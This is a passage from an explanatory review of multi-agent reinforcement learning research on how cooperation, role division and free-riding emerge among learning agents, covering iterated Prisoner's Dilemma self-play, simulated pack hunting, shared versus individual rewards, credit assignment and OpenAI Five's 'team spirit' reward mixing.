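In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) prove that training leads to cooperation in one special case. The agent plays against a copy of itself, remembers one round and starts out always defecting. Its starting estimates must be optimistic, meaning that they overstate the reward for cooperating under its initial policy. As the agent and its copy defect against each other, the estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls below the untested estimate for cooperating. Both then try cooperating in the same round and are rewarded for it. For a while they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Eventually the estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation also falls below the untested estimate for cooperating, and both agents then play Win-Stay,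 Lose-Shift.

If the step size and exploration rate are small enough, the learners come to cooperate with a probability as close to 1 as one likes. Bertrand and colleagues checked this prediction with 100 runs for each combination of the two values. Smaller values of both made cooperation more likely, and it never appeared at the highest exploration rate, 0.2.

Chance can also move agents out of defection. Q-learners often average their updates over a batch of recent experiences, and smaller batches give noisier averages. Geng and colleagues show that the rate of switching between equilibria falls exponentially with batch size. In a Stag Hunt with R = 4, S = 0, T = 2 and P = 1, agents that began by defecting reached cooperation sooner with smaller batches. In the Stag Hunt from the payoff table, neither outcome is risk-dominant because p* is exactly one half, but their formula still predicts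 that agents escape defection more often than they escape cooperation.

Their simulations of the repeated donation game support the theory only for very patient agents. With b = 5 and c = 1, cooperation is stable when γ is above 0.2 for Grim Trigger and 0.25 for Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. The simulations used γ = 0.999, so they show that training can reach cooperation far above these thresholds, but not whether it still does near them.

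The number of possible strategies also grows quickly with memory. An agent that remembers one round has four situations to respond to and 16 strategies that don't involve chance. Remembering two rounds gives it 65,536 such strategies, and remembering three gives it about 18 billion billion. Geng and colleagues find that three of the 16 could be stable. Their result doesn't cover agents with longer memories, which may have many more equilibria, some cooperative and some not.

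The proof by Bertrand and colleagues may not carry over to large neural networks, because it relies on a table in which the estimate for an action changes only when the agent tries that action. In a network, every update can also shift the estimates for other actions and situations, so an optimistic estimate may disappear before the agent has acted on it. Bertrand and colleagues also trained a small two-layer network, first against a random player and then against itself with gradually less exploration, and it reached Win-Stay, Lose-Shift after about 6,000 iterations. That result is encouraging, but the game had only four situations. Peysakhovich and Lerer point out that a network's design makes some policies easier to learn than others, so it can change the basins of attraction even when the payoffs stay the same.

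Self-play also matters to the proof because the two players share one set of estimates, so both stop defecting in the same round and neither has to cooperate alone while waiting for the other. Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations in which separately trained agents mostly played Win-Stay, Lose-Shift but kept switching between strategies. They leave to future work a proof for such agents, which are the relevant case when AI systems have different owners.

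## Hunting simulations in which agents learned to cooperate

In a simulated hunt, agents have to learn how to hunt together while their partners are still learning, whereas in a payoff table they can simply choose to. Researchers used Wolfpack, a simulation in which two wolves chase a prey around a grid, to test whether independent learners could learn to do this when only captures earned a reward.

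### Pack hunting in Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues gave each wolf its own neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. The network's only input was an image of the grid, reaching 15 squares ahead of the wolf and 10 to either side. The researchers trained pairs of wolves under different reward rules, varying the capture radius and the team reward for joint captures.

The measure of cooperation was the average number of wolves within the radius at each capture, which can range from one to two. This number rose with both the team reward and the radius. The team reward result is more convincing, because a larger radius will include the second wolf more often even if neither wolf changes its behaviour.

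The wolves learned two ways of hunting together. In one, they found each other and then went after the prey as a pair. In the other, the first wolf to find the prey waited for its partner before capturing it. The rules rewarded the wolves only for being close by when a capture happened, not for meeting up or waiting.

The settings also affected which dilemma the wolves faced. Different versions of Wolfpack produced payoff tables for all three classic games: Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Adjusting the team reward may therefore change the type of game as well as the strength of the incentive.

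### When waiting for a partner pays

Waiting is a gamble, because the partner may not come and the prey may get away. Here is a toy calculation with invented numbers. A wolf stands next to the prey and can pounce now for a reward of 1. If it waits, then at each step its partner arrives with probability a, the prey escapes with probability e, and otherwise nothing changes. If the partner arrives, each wolf receives M. The value of waiting, W, is then

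W = γ[aM + (1 − a − e)W]

and waiting beats pouncing (W > 1) when

a > [1 − γ(1 − e)] / [γ(M − 1)]

Suppose γ = 0.99, M = 2 and the prey has a 2% chance of escaping at each step. The wolf should wait only if its partner has more than a 3% chance of arriving at each step. Raising M to 5 lowers this threshold to about 0.75%, which fits the finding that larger team rewards produced more pack hunting. Early in training, however, the partner may seldom arrive, so the wolf may learn to pounce immediately. This leaves its partner no time to arrive, and both may settle on hunting alone, as in the Stag Hunt.

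With γ = 0.9 and M = 2, the partner would need a 13% chance of arriving at each step. More patient wolves, those with higher discount factors, should therefore be willing to wait for less reliable partners, but in the experiment they hunted alone more often.

### Why more patient agents defected more

Leibo and colleagues found the same pattern in Gathering, where the reason is fairly clear. Each apple earns 1 point. Hitting the rival twice with the beam earns no points but removes it for a set time, leaving the apples to the attacker. Because this benefit comes later, an agent that gives more weight to the future has more reason to attack. After 40 million training steps, agents fired most where apples were scarce or where a hit removed the rival for a long time. When apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, even patient agents didn't learn to attack, since removing the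 rival would have gained them nothing.

This explanation doesn't apply to Wolfpack, where a wolf cooperates by waiting and so has to delay its reward. Leibo and colleagues offer no explanation for that game.

Patience probably failed to help partly because the wolves had no memory. In the repeated donation game, patience supports cooperation because partners respond later to a defection. A wolf receives only the current image, and its network retains nothing from earlier ones. It can see that a partner is nearby, but not whether that partner deserted it in the last hunt. A wolf that hunts alone therefore risks no retaliation, so a high discount factor does not deter it. The lack of memory does not explain why patience made things worse.

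The harm may come from the learning process. At γ = 0.99, a reward 50 steps away keeps 61% of its value, while at γ = 0.9 it keeps about 0.5%. A patient wolf's estimates therefore depend much more on what its partner will do later, which should make the moving target problem worse. Lone hunting depends less on the partner, so its estimated value should be steadier. Training wolves with different discount factors alongside a cooperative partner that no longer learns would be one way to test this conjecture.

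Patience has had the opposite effect in some models that keep a record of past behaviour. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), Q-learners received feedback based on reputation. A higher discount factor greatly increased cooperation, which emerged only when the discount factor was high and the step size small. *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule* (2026) added reputation to the reward in a Prisoner's Dilemma played between neighbours. Reputation promoted cooperation more strongly as the discount factor rose, but the benefit disappeared when the factor was very high. Distant returns then counted almost as much as immediate ones, which diluted the local advantage reputation gave cooperators. Patience seems to favour whichever behaviour has better long-term consequences, if agents can learn what those are.

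### Larger networks and more experience

Leibo and colleagues also compared two sizes of neural network. Agents with the larger network defected less in Wolfpack but more in Gathering. The researchers argue that a larger network helps agents learn the more complicated behaviour, which is hunting as a pair in Wolfpack and aiming at a moving rival in Gathering. They didn't measure how hard each behaviour was to learn, and two network sizes are too few to establish a trend. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that more capable learners will cooperate more.

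In both games, agents defected less when they trained on their latest million experiences instead of their latest 100,000. In Wolfpack, the larger store gave them more opportunity to learn to capture prey together. In Gathering, the researchers think it helped agents dodge the beam more than it helped them aim it. A larger store also holds more outdated experience of the partner, but in these games the benefit of the extra experience evidently outweighed that drawback.

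Capacity also mattered in a recent experiment with language models, but it wasn't enough by itself. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) gave each of seven agents its own trainable add-on to a small model. The agents played Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if someone cleans a river. Without being assigned roles, they split into three cleaners that collected no apples, three eaters that collected 57 to 60 each, and one helper that barely moved. The split depended on each agent having its own add-on and choosing from a short menu of options. It collapsed when the agents had to write out coordinates instead.

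### Slower predators and a shared reward

In Wolfpack, both wolves did much the same job. Biologists use the term collaborative hunting only when predators take different, complementary roles, such as chasing the prey and blocking its escape. They have observed this in lions and chimpanzees and often attributed it to advanced cognition, but there are also reports of it in birds, reptiles and fish. In *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues (2024) examined whether simple learners would develop such roles, and under what conditions.

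The agents were discs moving around a square area with no obstacles. At each step, an agent could accelerate in one of 12 directions or do nothing. Each agent learned independently, using its own Q-learning network, which took the current positions and velocities of all the agents as input. A predator received a reward of 1 for a capture and lost 1 for leaving the area, while the prey lost 1 for being caught or leaving. Each hunt lasted up to 30 seconds, in steps of a tenth of a second, and the agents trained for a million hunts.

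The researchers varied three things:

- the number of predators, from one to three
- the predators' acceleration, which was 120%, 100% or 80% of the prey's
- the reward, which went either only to the predator that made the capture or to all of them

A lone predator has nobody to share with, so this makes 15 conditions: three for one predator and six each for two and three.

A lone predator that was at least as fast as the prey succeeded in 99% of hunts. A partner could add little, so the researchers concentrated on predators slower than the prey. A slow predator rarely caught anything alone, but success rose sharply with a second predator and again with a third.

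More hunters will catch more prey even if they ignore each other, so Tsutsui and colleagues calculated what independent hunters would achieve:

Hₙ = 1 − (1 − H₁)ⁿ

H₁ is the success rate of one predator, and Hₙ is the success rate of n predators. If a lone predator succeeded in 10% of hunts, for example, two independent ones would succeed in 19% and three in 27%. The trained groups did much better than this prediction in every slow condition except the one with two predators and individual rewards.

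A success rate higher than predicted doesn't prove that the predators divided the work, because several pursuers leave the prey less room to escape even if each is just chasing it. The success rate also includes hunts in which the prey left the area, although predators received no reward for this in training. In their reply to reviewers, Tsutsui and colleagues say that trained prey sometimes fled across the boundary, particularly when facing more than one predator.

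### Chasers and blockers

Where the agents spent their time is better evidence of their roles. The researchers divided the area into 1,600 cells, mapped how often each agent was in each cell, and correlated each predator's map with the prey's. A predator that follows the prey will have a map similar to the prey's, unlike one that lies in wait.

| Slow predators | Reward | Correlation of each predator's map with the prey's |
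|---|---|---|
| One | – | 0.95 |
| Two | individual | 0.83, 0.78 |
| Two | shared | 0.65, 0.01 |
| Three | individual | 0.41, 0.56, 0.45 |
| Three | shared | 0.17, 0.54, 0.03 |

Both members of a pair chased the prey when they had individual rewards, but when they shared rewards, one chased while the other stayed mostly in a few places where it could block the prey's path. In one example, both kinds of pair started from the same positions. The predators with individual rewards took similar routes and still hadn't caught the prey after 30 seconds, while those with shared rewards took different routes and caught it in 3 seconds. Predators generally kept their roles from one hunt to the next but could swap when necessary.

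A likely reason is that a predator that blocks the prey often leaves the capture to its partner. It then earns nothing under individual rewards, but as much as the chaser under shared rewards. Sharing could also have encouraged free-riding, and in some other experiments shared rewards failed to produce cooperation. But a slow chaser rarely succeeds alone, so a predator that did nothing would lose most of its own expected reward, whereas with faster predators it would lose very little.

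These trained agents have clear roles, but it's less clear how reliably training produces them. The ten "random seeds" for each condition are ten sets of starting positions for agents that had already been trained, rather than ten separate training runs, as the term usually means. The very small error bars show that behaviour was consistent from hunt to hunt, but they don't show whether a new training run would lead to the same division of roles.

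Three predators also did about as well with individual rewards as with shared ones, although with individual rewards all three predators' maps had a similar, moderate correlation with the prey's. Tsutsui and colleagues suggest that the confined space partly explains this. Even without shared rewards, predators sometimes trapped the prey against the boundary or took advantage of another predator's chase to cut off the prey's escape.

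One reviewer saw a significant problem: it's hard to call a hunt collaboration if the hunters don't share the reward. The researchers agreed that it might be a more limited form of cooperation. They compared it to the hunting of groupers and giant moray eels, which hunt together without sharing their prey but may each get some over repeated hunts. The simulated predators also ended up dividing the captures among themselves. They gave up no private gain for a joint one, so in this report's terms their success is better described as coordination, or as a useful side effect of several agents chasing the same prey.

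Boundaries have helped pursuers in other simulations too. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Pursuit using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), groups of three often drove their target towards a wall, then split up to block it from both sides. Groups of eight relied less on walls and surrounded the target instead. In *Parametrized Graph Convolutional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Hybrid Action Spaces*, agents unexpectedly learned to pin targets against the edge of the area. They also learned to encircle them, but this is weaker evidence of emergent cooperation because the designers had rewarded coordinated hits directly. The reviewer of Tsutsui and colleagues' hunting study pointed out that wild dogs hunt in larger packs over much larger areas. In open country, a group of three might need shared rewards as much as a pair did, but the researchers didn't test this.

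Their discount factor was 0.9, which another reviewer called "wildly low". At that value, a capture three seconds away is worth only about 4% of an immediate one. But the predators had no smaller prey to catch in the meantime, so a heavily discounted capture was still the best reward available. The blocker's long wait therefore doesn't conflict with the toy calculation for Wolfpack, where the wolf could make a lone capture immediately.

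### Roles without a theory of mind

Tsutsui and colleagues' predators used networks that took in the current positions and velocities and produced a value for each possible action. They had no component designed for theory of mind, the ability to represent what others believe, want or intend. People often assume that dividing roles requires this ability.

To find out what the networks had learned to represent, the researchers examined the activity in the networks' last hidden layers using t-SNE, a method that maps similar patterns of activity close together. The patterns separated clearly according to how far each predator was from the prey when the predators were trained with shared rewards, but not when they were trained with individual rewards. The distance between the other predator and the prey was not among the inputs, so the networks must have computed it from the positions.

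The researchers then hand-coded a pair of predators with rules based on distance. One could chase, take a shortcut or approach directly. The other either chased or went to a spot near the top or bottom of the area and waited. This pair behaved much like the trained one, so fairly simple rules are enough to produce the roles. But the researchers had taken the waiting spots from the trained agents, so the rules summarize what those agents learned. They don't show that the networks use the same rules internally.

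The reviewers raised several objections:

- **Hidden models of the partner.** A network without an explicit model of its partner could still have an implicit one in its weights. The researchers accepted that this would be difficult to rule out. They dropped the claim that the agents did not model each other's abilities and wrote instead that the agents had no explicit mechanism comparable to aspects of theory of mind.
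- **Correlation.** The t-SNE maps show that activity varies with distance, not that it causes the behaviour. Showing this would require changing the activity and observing what the predators then did. The researchers didn't run such a test, and replaced "mediated by" with weaker wording such as "related to".
- **The need for reinforcement learning.** One reviewer asked whether networks trained to copy the handwritten rules would develop similar representations. The researchers tried it and got fairly similar maps, although the copies predicted the right action only 60–70% of the time at best. They replied that reinforcement learning was still necessary to compare the 15 conditions, since no large set of controlled data on real hunts exists.

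The third result weakens the argument based on the maps, because distance-based patterns also appear in networks that only copy. It doesn't affect the main behavioural finding that predators trained only on rewards for captures took up complementary roles, even though no part of the system was built to reason about a partner.

### Human-controlled prey

The predators had trained against prey that learned alongside them, so they might have specialised in catching that opponent. To check, Tsutsui and colleagues had ten men aged 22 to 25 steer the prey with a joystick. Each man played 50 hunts in each of the five conditions with slow predators. As before, larger groups caught the prey more often and more quickly.

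The predators' network activity looked quite different than in the original hunts, which suggests that the human players created unfamiliar situations. A lone predator occasionally responded by staying in one place, but predators in groups rarely did. The human players were easier to catch than the trained prey.

This test changed the prey but kept each blocker with the chaser it had trained with. The results therefore don't show whether the agents would keep their roles with a new partner that waits in the same corner, or with one that doesn't wait at all.

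### Predators that hunt together without coordinating

Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026) directly tested one of these findings in the closest follow-up, *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*. Based on Tsutsui and colleagues' results, they predicted that predators would coordinate more when slower than the prey. They recorded this and other predictions before measuring coordination, and trained ten sets of agents for each main condition.

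In one simulation, two predators chased two prey on a grid of 5 × 5 or 8 × 8 squares. A predator could catch prey alone. It received a reward of 100 for doing so and lost 5 at every step. In different versions of the game, the predators were faster than the prey, equally fast or slower, and had limited or unlimited stamina. Some predators were independent Q-learners with individual rewards. Others used central Q-learning, in which a team keeps one table of values for its joint actions and learns from its members' combined reward.

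Atif and colleagues required more than a high capture rate as evidence that two predators were coordinating. The pair had to gain more from hunting together than each predator would gain from hunting with a random partner. It also had to catch prey together, or flank it from opposite sides, more often than random predators did.

On the small grid, trained predators caught prey together more often than random ones in 20 of 24 comparisons, but they flanked it less often in 21 of the 24 because they usually came from the same side. Only two comparisons met the full definition of coordination, and neither did once the agents stopped making occasional random moves. No comparison on the larger grid met the definition. Atif and colleagues note that two predators that each chase the nearest prey would produce the same pattern.

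In Wolfpack, the number of wolves per capture measures whether the second wolf was nearby, so wolves that happened to chase the same prey could score well. The two strategies that Leibo and colleagues describe, meeting up first and waiting beside the prey, are better evidence that the wolves took account of each other. High reward is no more reliable a measure of cooperation. In a cooking game in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, a pair of agents earned a high reward even though one waited about 72% of the time and they never handed each other anything.

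The prediction about slower predators also failed. On the small grid of 25 squares, predators caught prey together most often when predators and prey were equally fast, and least often when the prey were faster. This does not necessarily contradict Tsutsui and colleagues' findings, because the experiments differed in important ways. The prey had little room to run on the small grid. Some teams needed only about 41 steps to make two captures even when the prey was faster, so hunting alone was probably never as hopeless as it was for a slow predator in Tsutsui and colleagues' open square. The independent learners also had individual rewards, and Tsutsui and colleagues' pairs had not divided roles under individual rewards either.

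In one variant of central Q-learning, predators did gain from hunting together, as expected. Both carried out whichever joint action the team's table rated best. With faster prey and unlimited stamina, this cut the capture time on the small grid from 40.8 steps to 23.7. These predators also flanked more, but they still didn't meet the full definition, since a later check found that they caught prey together no more often than random predators. The benefit disappeared on the larger grid, where the team had explored too little to find good joint actions. In 80–94% of the situations it met, it had never tried the joint action its table rated best.

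According to Atif and colleagues, relative speed has affected joint success in other pursuit studies. In one of these, *Emergent behaviors in multiagent pursuit evasion games*, Xu and Dang (2025) trained both pursuers and evaders on a bounded grid and distinguished six basic pursuit actions, including flanking. There is less evidence on whether cooperation survives once the prey adapts. Atif and colleagues froze the policies of some independent predators and trained new prey against them. On the small grid with unlimited stamina, the new prey lasted 10.7 to 47.3 steps longer than the original prey. The new prey had 100,000 hunts to find weaknesses in the predators' policies, whereas Tsutsui and colleagues' human players had only 50 per condition.

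The best way to connect the two studies would be to give independent predators a shared reward, make the prey hard to catch alone, and measure whether the predators flank it, but that experiment is still missing. Atif and colleagues trained independent learners on a team reward, but they gave it to the prey as well and measured only how long the hunts lasted. At equal speeds on the small grid, sharing made hunts 3.3 steps longer. On the larger grid, it made them 4.9 to 10.9 steps shorter in five of the six settings. Because sharing changed the rewards of both sides, these figures don't show whether it helped the predators or hindered the prey.

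## Experiments in which shared rewards failed to produce cooperation

In Tsutsui and colleagues' hunts, slow pairs divided the work only when both predators received a reward for each capture, but there was no penalty for moving. Zhao, Tang and colleagues penalized predators for moving in *Sharing is Not Needed*, presented at a workshop in 2021, and reached the opposite conclusion. Their groups killed more prey when each predator kept the reward for its own kills.

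### Dividing one kill

In the simulation, a group of predators chases a single prey around two obstacles. A predator bites the prey by colliding with it, and one in five bites is fatal. Predators earn a reward only for kills. The prey also learns, and it loses reward whenever a predator bites it. An episode lasts 75 steps and can include several kills.

A predator pays for the force it uses to move:

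Cᵢ = a × Fᵢ

Fᵢ is the force predator i exerts, and a is a cost ratio that the researchers varied. Each predator bears its own cost, however the group divides the kill.

A number called the selfish index, s, sets that division. Predator i's share of the reward is proportional to

(dᵢ + 1 − k)⁻ˢ

Here dᵢ is the predator's distance from the kill and k is the smallest possible distance between two agents, so a predator touching the prey has a weight of 1. The researchers modelled this on chimpanzees, which tend to get more of a kill the closer they are to it. Suppose a kill is worth 10 and three predators are nearby, one touching the prey and the others half a unit and a full unit further away from it. With s = 2, their weights are 1, 1/1.5² = 0.44 and 1/2² = 0.25, which gives the following division.

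| Selfish index | Touching the prey | Half a unit further | One unit further |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 5.9 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

An index of 0 therefore means equal shares, and 10,000 amounts to an individual reward. Zhao and colleagues tested these two extremes and five values in between.

The predators learned with MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient). During training, each predator judges its actions using every agent's observations and a prediction of what the others will do next, but it chooses those actions from its own observation alone. After 60,000 training episodes, the researchers tested each group against prey drawn at random from all the trained prey, so a group couldn't score well just by learning the habits of one opponent.

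### Predators that stop moving

As groups grew, the number of kills rose roughly in a straight line when predators were rewarded individually, but stayed level or fell when they shared rewards equally. In groups of six, each increase in the selfish index brought more kills. Faster prey reduced the number of kills under every way of dividing the reward, but predators with individual rewards did best at every speed.

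The cost of movement made the largest difference. Predators that shared rewards equally almost stopped moving at even a small cost, and they earned nothing once the cost ratio reached 0.01. Predators rewarded individually still killed many prey at the highest cost tested.

A toy calculation shows why. Suppose a kill is worth 10, and a predator that joins the chase raises the chance of a kill by 10 percentage points at a cost of 0.3. By joining, it adds 1 to the group's expected reward. In a group of three with equal shares, it receives 0.33 of this, just enough to cover its cost. In a group of six it receives 0.17, so it does better to stay put. If the same is true for the other five, nobody hunts. In general, joining pays only if

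(increase in the chance of a kill) × (value of a kill) / n > cost

where n is the size of the group. Larger groups and higher costs both make free-riding more attractive. A predator with an individual reward weighs the cost against its own chance of making the kill, and this includes kills it would take from a partner. It may therefore keep running even when an extra hunter adds little.

When some agents free-ride, others may still keep working. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) analyses a game between two identical players. Without strategic risk aversion, which is roughly an agent's caution about changes in its partner's behaviour, the game has one equilibrium with equal effort and two in which one player leaves most of the effort to the other. As the players become more cautious, free-riding decreases, and past a certain threshold only the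 equal-effort equilibrium remains.

The group-size result is harder to interpret than the cost result because Zhao and colleagues averaged it over all the movement costs and prey speeds. The average includes runs in which predators with equal shares hardly moved, so it doesn't show how equal sharing works in large groups when movement is free.

A straight-line rise in kills doesn't show that predators with individual rewards were cooperating, because the total would also rise in a straight line if every hunter ignored the others and added its own kills. The researchers illustrate one predator moving to block the prey instead of chasing it, but they mainly measured the number of kills, not the roles predators took. They also didn't subtract a penalty for movement from the value of the kills, so some of the extra hunting may have been a net loss.

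### Changing the reward after training

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether coordination persists when incentives change. They trained predators with individual rewards for 60,000 episodes, by which point the predators knew how to hunt. They then trained them for another 60,000 episodes, either with the same rewards or with the reward for each kill shared equally, and changed nothing else.

Predators that switched to equal shares made significantly fewer kills, both at a cost ratio of 0.02 and when movement was free. Learned coordination can therefore break down when incentives change, even among predators that already hunt well.

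Free-riding can explain the decline when moving carries a penalty, but not when it doesn't, because a predator then gains nothing by standing still. In that case, equal shares probably disrupted learning in some other way, perhaps by making it harder for each predator to identify which of its own actions had helped.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that coordination under shared rewards is not a Nash equilibrium, because the predators abandoned it in further training. That is plausible when moving reduces reward, but the test doesn't prove it. All the predators kept learning, so coordination could have broken down because several policies changed at once, even if no predator could have gained by changing its own policy alone. A better test would train one predator while keeping the others' policies fixed.

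### Why the two hunting studies disagree

The two studies differ in several ways that could matter.

| | Tsutsui and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Movement cost | none | varied, starting from zero |
| Learning algorithm | independent Q-learning | MADDPG, with information about all agents during training |
| Group size | one to three predators | larger groups, including six |
| Shared reward | every predator rewarded for a capture | one reward divided among the predators |
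| Reward signal | any contact with the prey | one bite in five |
| Main evidence | success rates and roles | number of kills |

Movement cost is the best-supported explanation, because Zhao and colleagues varied it within their own simulation. But it can't explain everything, since switching to equal shares reduced kills even when movement was free. Tsutsui and colleagues list energy cost among the factors their model leaves out.

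The size of the shared reward probably matters too, but only if movement has a cost. Tsutsui and colleagues rewarded every predator when one of them caught the prey, and they do not mention dividing the reward. With an undivided reward, a predator in the group of six above would expect to gain 1 by joining the chase, not 0.17, and would join despite the cost of 0.3. If movement is free, dividing every reward by six does not change which policy is best.

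Zhao and colleagues' predators also shared the reward for a kill but not the penalty for chasing. If all six split both equally, a predator that joined the chase would gain 0.17 and lose 0.05, so it would join. Their result therefore doesn't apply to agents whose rewards are identical. *s$^3$* (2026), a recent method for training teams of language models, does penalize the whole team's effort, but only when the team succeeds, because penalizing effort in failed attempts would reward a failing team for quitting early.

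Group size may explain some of the disagreement. Tsutsui and colleagues found that the advantage of shared rewards disappeared in groups of three, the largest they tested, which did about as well with individual rewards. Zhao and colleagues' results with larger groups may continue this trend.

Neither team ran both algorithms in the same hunt, so the effect of the learning algorithm remains untested. MADDPG gives each predator more information about its partners during training, so it isn't an obvious reason for reward sharing to fail. Rare kills might explain the failure, since they give predators less feedback to learn from. Researchers could settle much of the disagreement by adding a movement penalty to Tsutsui and colleagues' simulation and comparing a divided reward with a full reward for every predator.

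### Which action helped?

The credit assignment problem can make shared rewards fail even when effort is free. A rough calculation shows how it grows with the size of a team. Suppose that a good action by one agent adds δ to the team's total reward and that each of n agents receives an equal share. The agent sees its reward rise by δ/n. Meanwhile, its teammates' rewards vary for reasons unrelated to its action. If they vary independently, each with standard deviation σ, they add noise of σ√(n − 1)/n. The ratio of signal to noise is then

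δ / (σ√(n − 1))

Going from two agents to ten cuts this ratio to a third, so an agent needs about nine times as many attempts to detect that the action helped.

Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023) prove in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* that as a team grows, the average reward it shares approaches a fixed value whatever any one member does, so the reward carries less information about each member's actions. But they also show why some sharing helps. In their simplest example, agents move between two places, and the first gives a reward only after an agent has visited the second. The second gives no reward, so a lone agent gains nothing immediately by going there. An agent in a team gets a share if a teammate is collecting the reward at that moment, which makes it more likely to learn to visit the second place.

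In a test on a slightly larger version with two extra, worthless places, a lone Q-learner earned 25.2% of the best possible reward and a pair earned 66.5%. Adding more agents brought diminishing returns. Members of large teams learned similar value estimates for every action, and they visited the enabling place too often and the place that gave the reward too rarely.

The same pattern appeared in Cleanup, where apples grow only if someone cleans a river. Teams of two and four did best, with half the agents cleaning and half picking apples. In a team of six, three agents cleaned, but two of them worked on the same stretch of river and added few apples. Crowding may explain part of this decline, because Radke and colleagues added agents to the game as they made the team larger. Teams of two to four also did best in a third game, where agents had to gather both food and water.

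*Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (Li and Li, 2026) supports the idea that individual rewards work better than shared ones at larger scales. In its simulations, drones with limited batteries had to complete tasks at different locations. Drones could work on the same task, and a mission succeeded only if they finished every task and all had enough charge to return. As the area and the number of drones grew, rewarding each drone for its own actions worked better than giving all of them the same reward, and it took fewer steps. But the individual scheme also included a collective reward for finishing all the tasks, so the drones' rewards were still partly shared.

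Credit is even harder to assign when an agent can't see the action that helped it. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards compare this to a neighbour leaving a parking space free for you without your knowing. In their grid world, each agent gets an individual reward for unlocking its own door, but the agents get a larger collective reward only if they all unlock theirs.

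One remedy is to replace the team reward with an estimate of what each agent contributed. *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (2025) uses a language model to rank situations in a rescue game, then turns the rankings into individual rewards. In one example, an agent lost reward for doing nothing special while its teammate made good progress. This discourages laziness, but a similar rule could penalize a predator for waiting in the right place to block the prey.

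Large teams don't always need such corrections. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains a team of language models on one collective signal, without separate credit for each agent, and the models learn their own roles. It also cites earlier work in which agents trained on team rewards alone matched more elaborate methods in the video game StarCraft and divided the work in a game of hide-and-seek. However, the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists free-riding under shared rewards as a recurring failure in teams of language models. Learning is slower and less reliable when each agent's contribution is unclear, but agents can sometimes overcome this with enough experience.

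### Sharing part of the reward

A designer can also start with mostly individual rewards and share more as training goes on. OpenAI did this with OpenAI Five, a system that beat the world champions at Dota 2 in 2019. Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five characters, called heroes, try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the formula for each hero's reward:

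(1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team's average reward

OpenAI called τ (tau) "team spirit". Suppose one hero earns 10 and its four teammates earn nothing, so the team average is 2. At τ = 0.3, the hero gets 7.6 and each teammate gets 0.6. At τ = 0.8, the hero gets 3.6 and each teammate gets 1.6.

*Dota Reward Function* (dfarhi, 2018), which describes an earlier version of the system, reports raising τ from 0.2 to 0.97 during training. Low values let the heroes learn the effects of their own actions, while high values later stopped them from pursuing their own reward at the team's expense. In 2019, 13 days into a second full training run, OpenAI began raising τ from 0.3 to 0.8. It had planned to raise it to 1 eventually, but the agents matched the original system's skill before then.

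A smaller experiment compared fixed values of τ. No sharing (τ = 0) worked best at the start, but values of 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it, and 0.5 gave the fastest progress at the later skill levels tested. The experiment covered only early training, up to a rating of about 175, compared with 254 for the version that beat the champions. OpenAI expected full sharing to work best later in training but didn't test this. Even at τ = 0, all five heroes received a reward for winning and for destroying important buildings, so the experiment never included purely individual rewards.

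OpenAI Five's agents improved as sharing increased, whereas Zhao and colleagues' predators got worse. One important difference is that OpenAI shared losses as well as gains. A hero lost reward for taking damage or dying, and team spirit spread that loss across the team, so a hero that left the dangerous work to its teammates still lost reward when they were hurt or killed. Increasing the sharing gradually may have helped too, but neither experiment separates its effect from that of sharing losses.

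The best amount of sharing can also depend on whom an agent shares with. *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (2022) gives each agent a credo, a set of weights on its own reward, the reward of each team it belongs to, and the reward of the whole population. *Dynamic Reward Sharing to Enhance Learning in the Context of Multiagent Teams* (Tilbury and Radke, 2025) lets agents learn these weights. Each agent had one policy for playing Cleanup and another that adjusted its weights every 96 episodes.

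In their version, the weights determine how much an agent keeps and how much it puts into each common pot. The agents then divide each pot in proportion to the percentages they pledged. Suppose an apple picker earns a reward of 10 and pledges 80% to a pot it shares with a river cleaner, who earns nothing and pledges 50%. The pot contains 8, of which the picker gets 4.9 and the cleaner 3.1. With the 2 it kept, the picker ends up with 6.9. If it pledged only 50%, it would end up with 7.5 and the cleaner with 2.5. An agent that learns its own weights therefore has a short-term reason to share less. It has a reason to keep sharing only if it learns that its harvest depends on the cleaner getting a share.

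Tilbury and Radke put six agents in three teams of two. Agents that began by sharing everything with the whole population, but could adjust their sharing weights, earned 34.2% more than agents that kept sharing everything. Agents that always shared only with their partner earned slightly more than that, but their earnings were less equal. Tilbury and Radke then trained new agents using the weights the first group had learned. These agents earned the most, slightly more than the fixed pairs, and their earnings were much more equal.

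Because the population stayed at six throughout, crowding can't explain the result as it might in Radke and colleagues' experiment. The agents did better when their weights differed from one another than when they shared rewards fully, which suggests that the best reward may depend on an agent's role. Both studies used Cleanup, though, where some agents must do unrewarded work before others can earn anything. Other weights might work better in a game without that division.

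### Exploration and a shared network

Agents can fail to cooperate even when each receives its own reward and cooperation could last. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026), 900 agents on a 30 × 30 grid repeatedly played a Prisoner's Dilemma with their four neighbours. The agents had separate rewards but shared one neural network, which learned from all their experiences and chose all their actions.

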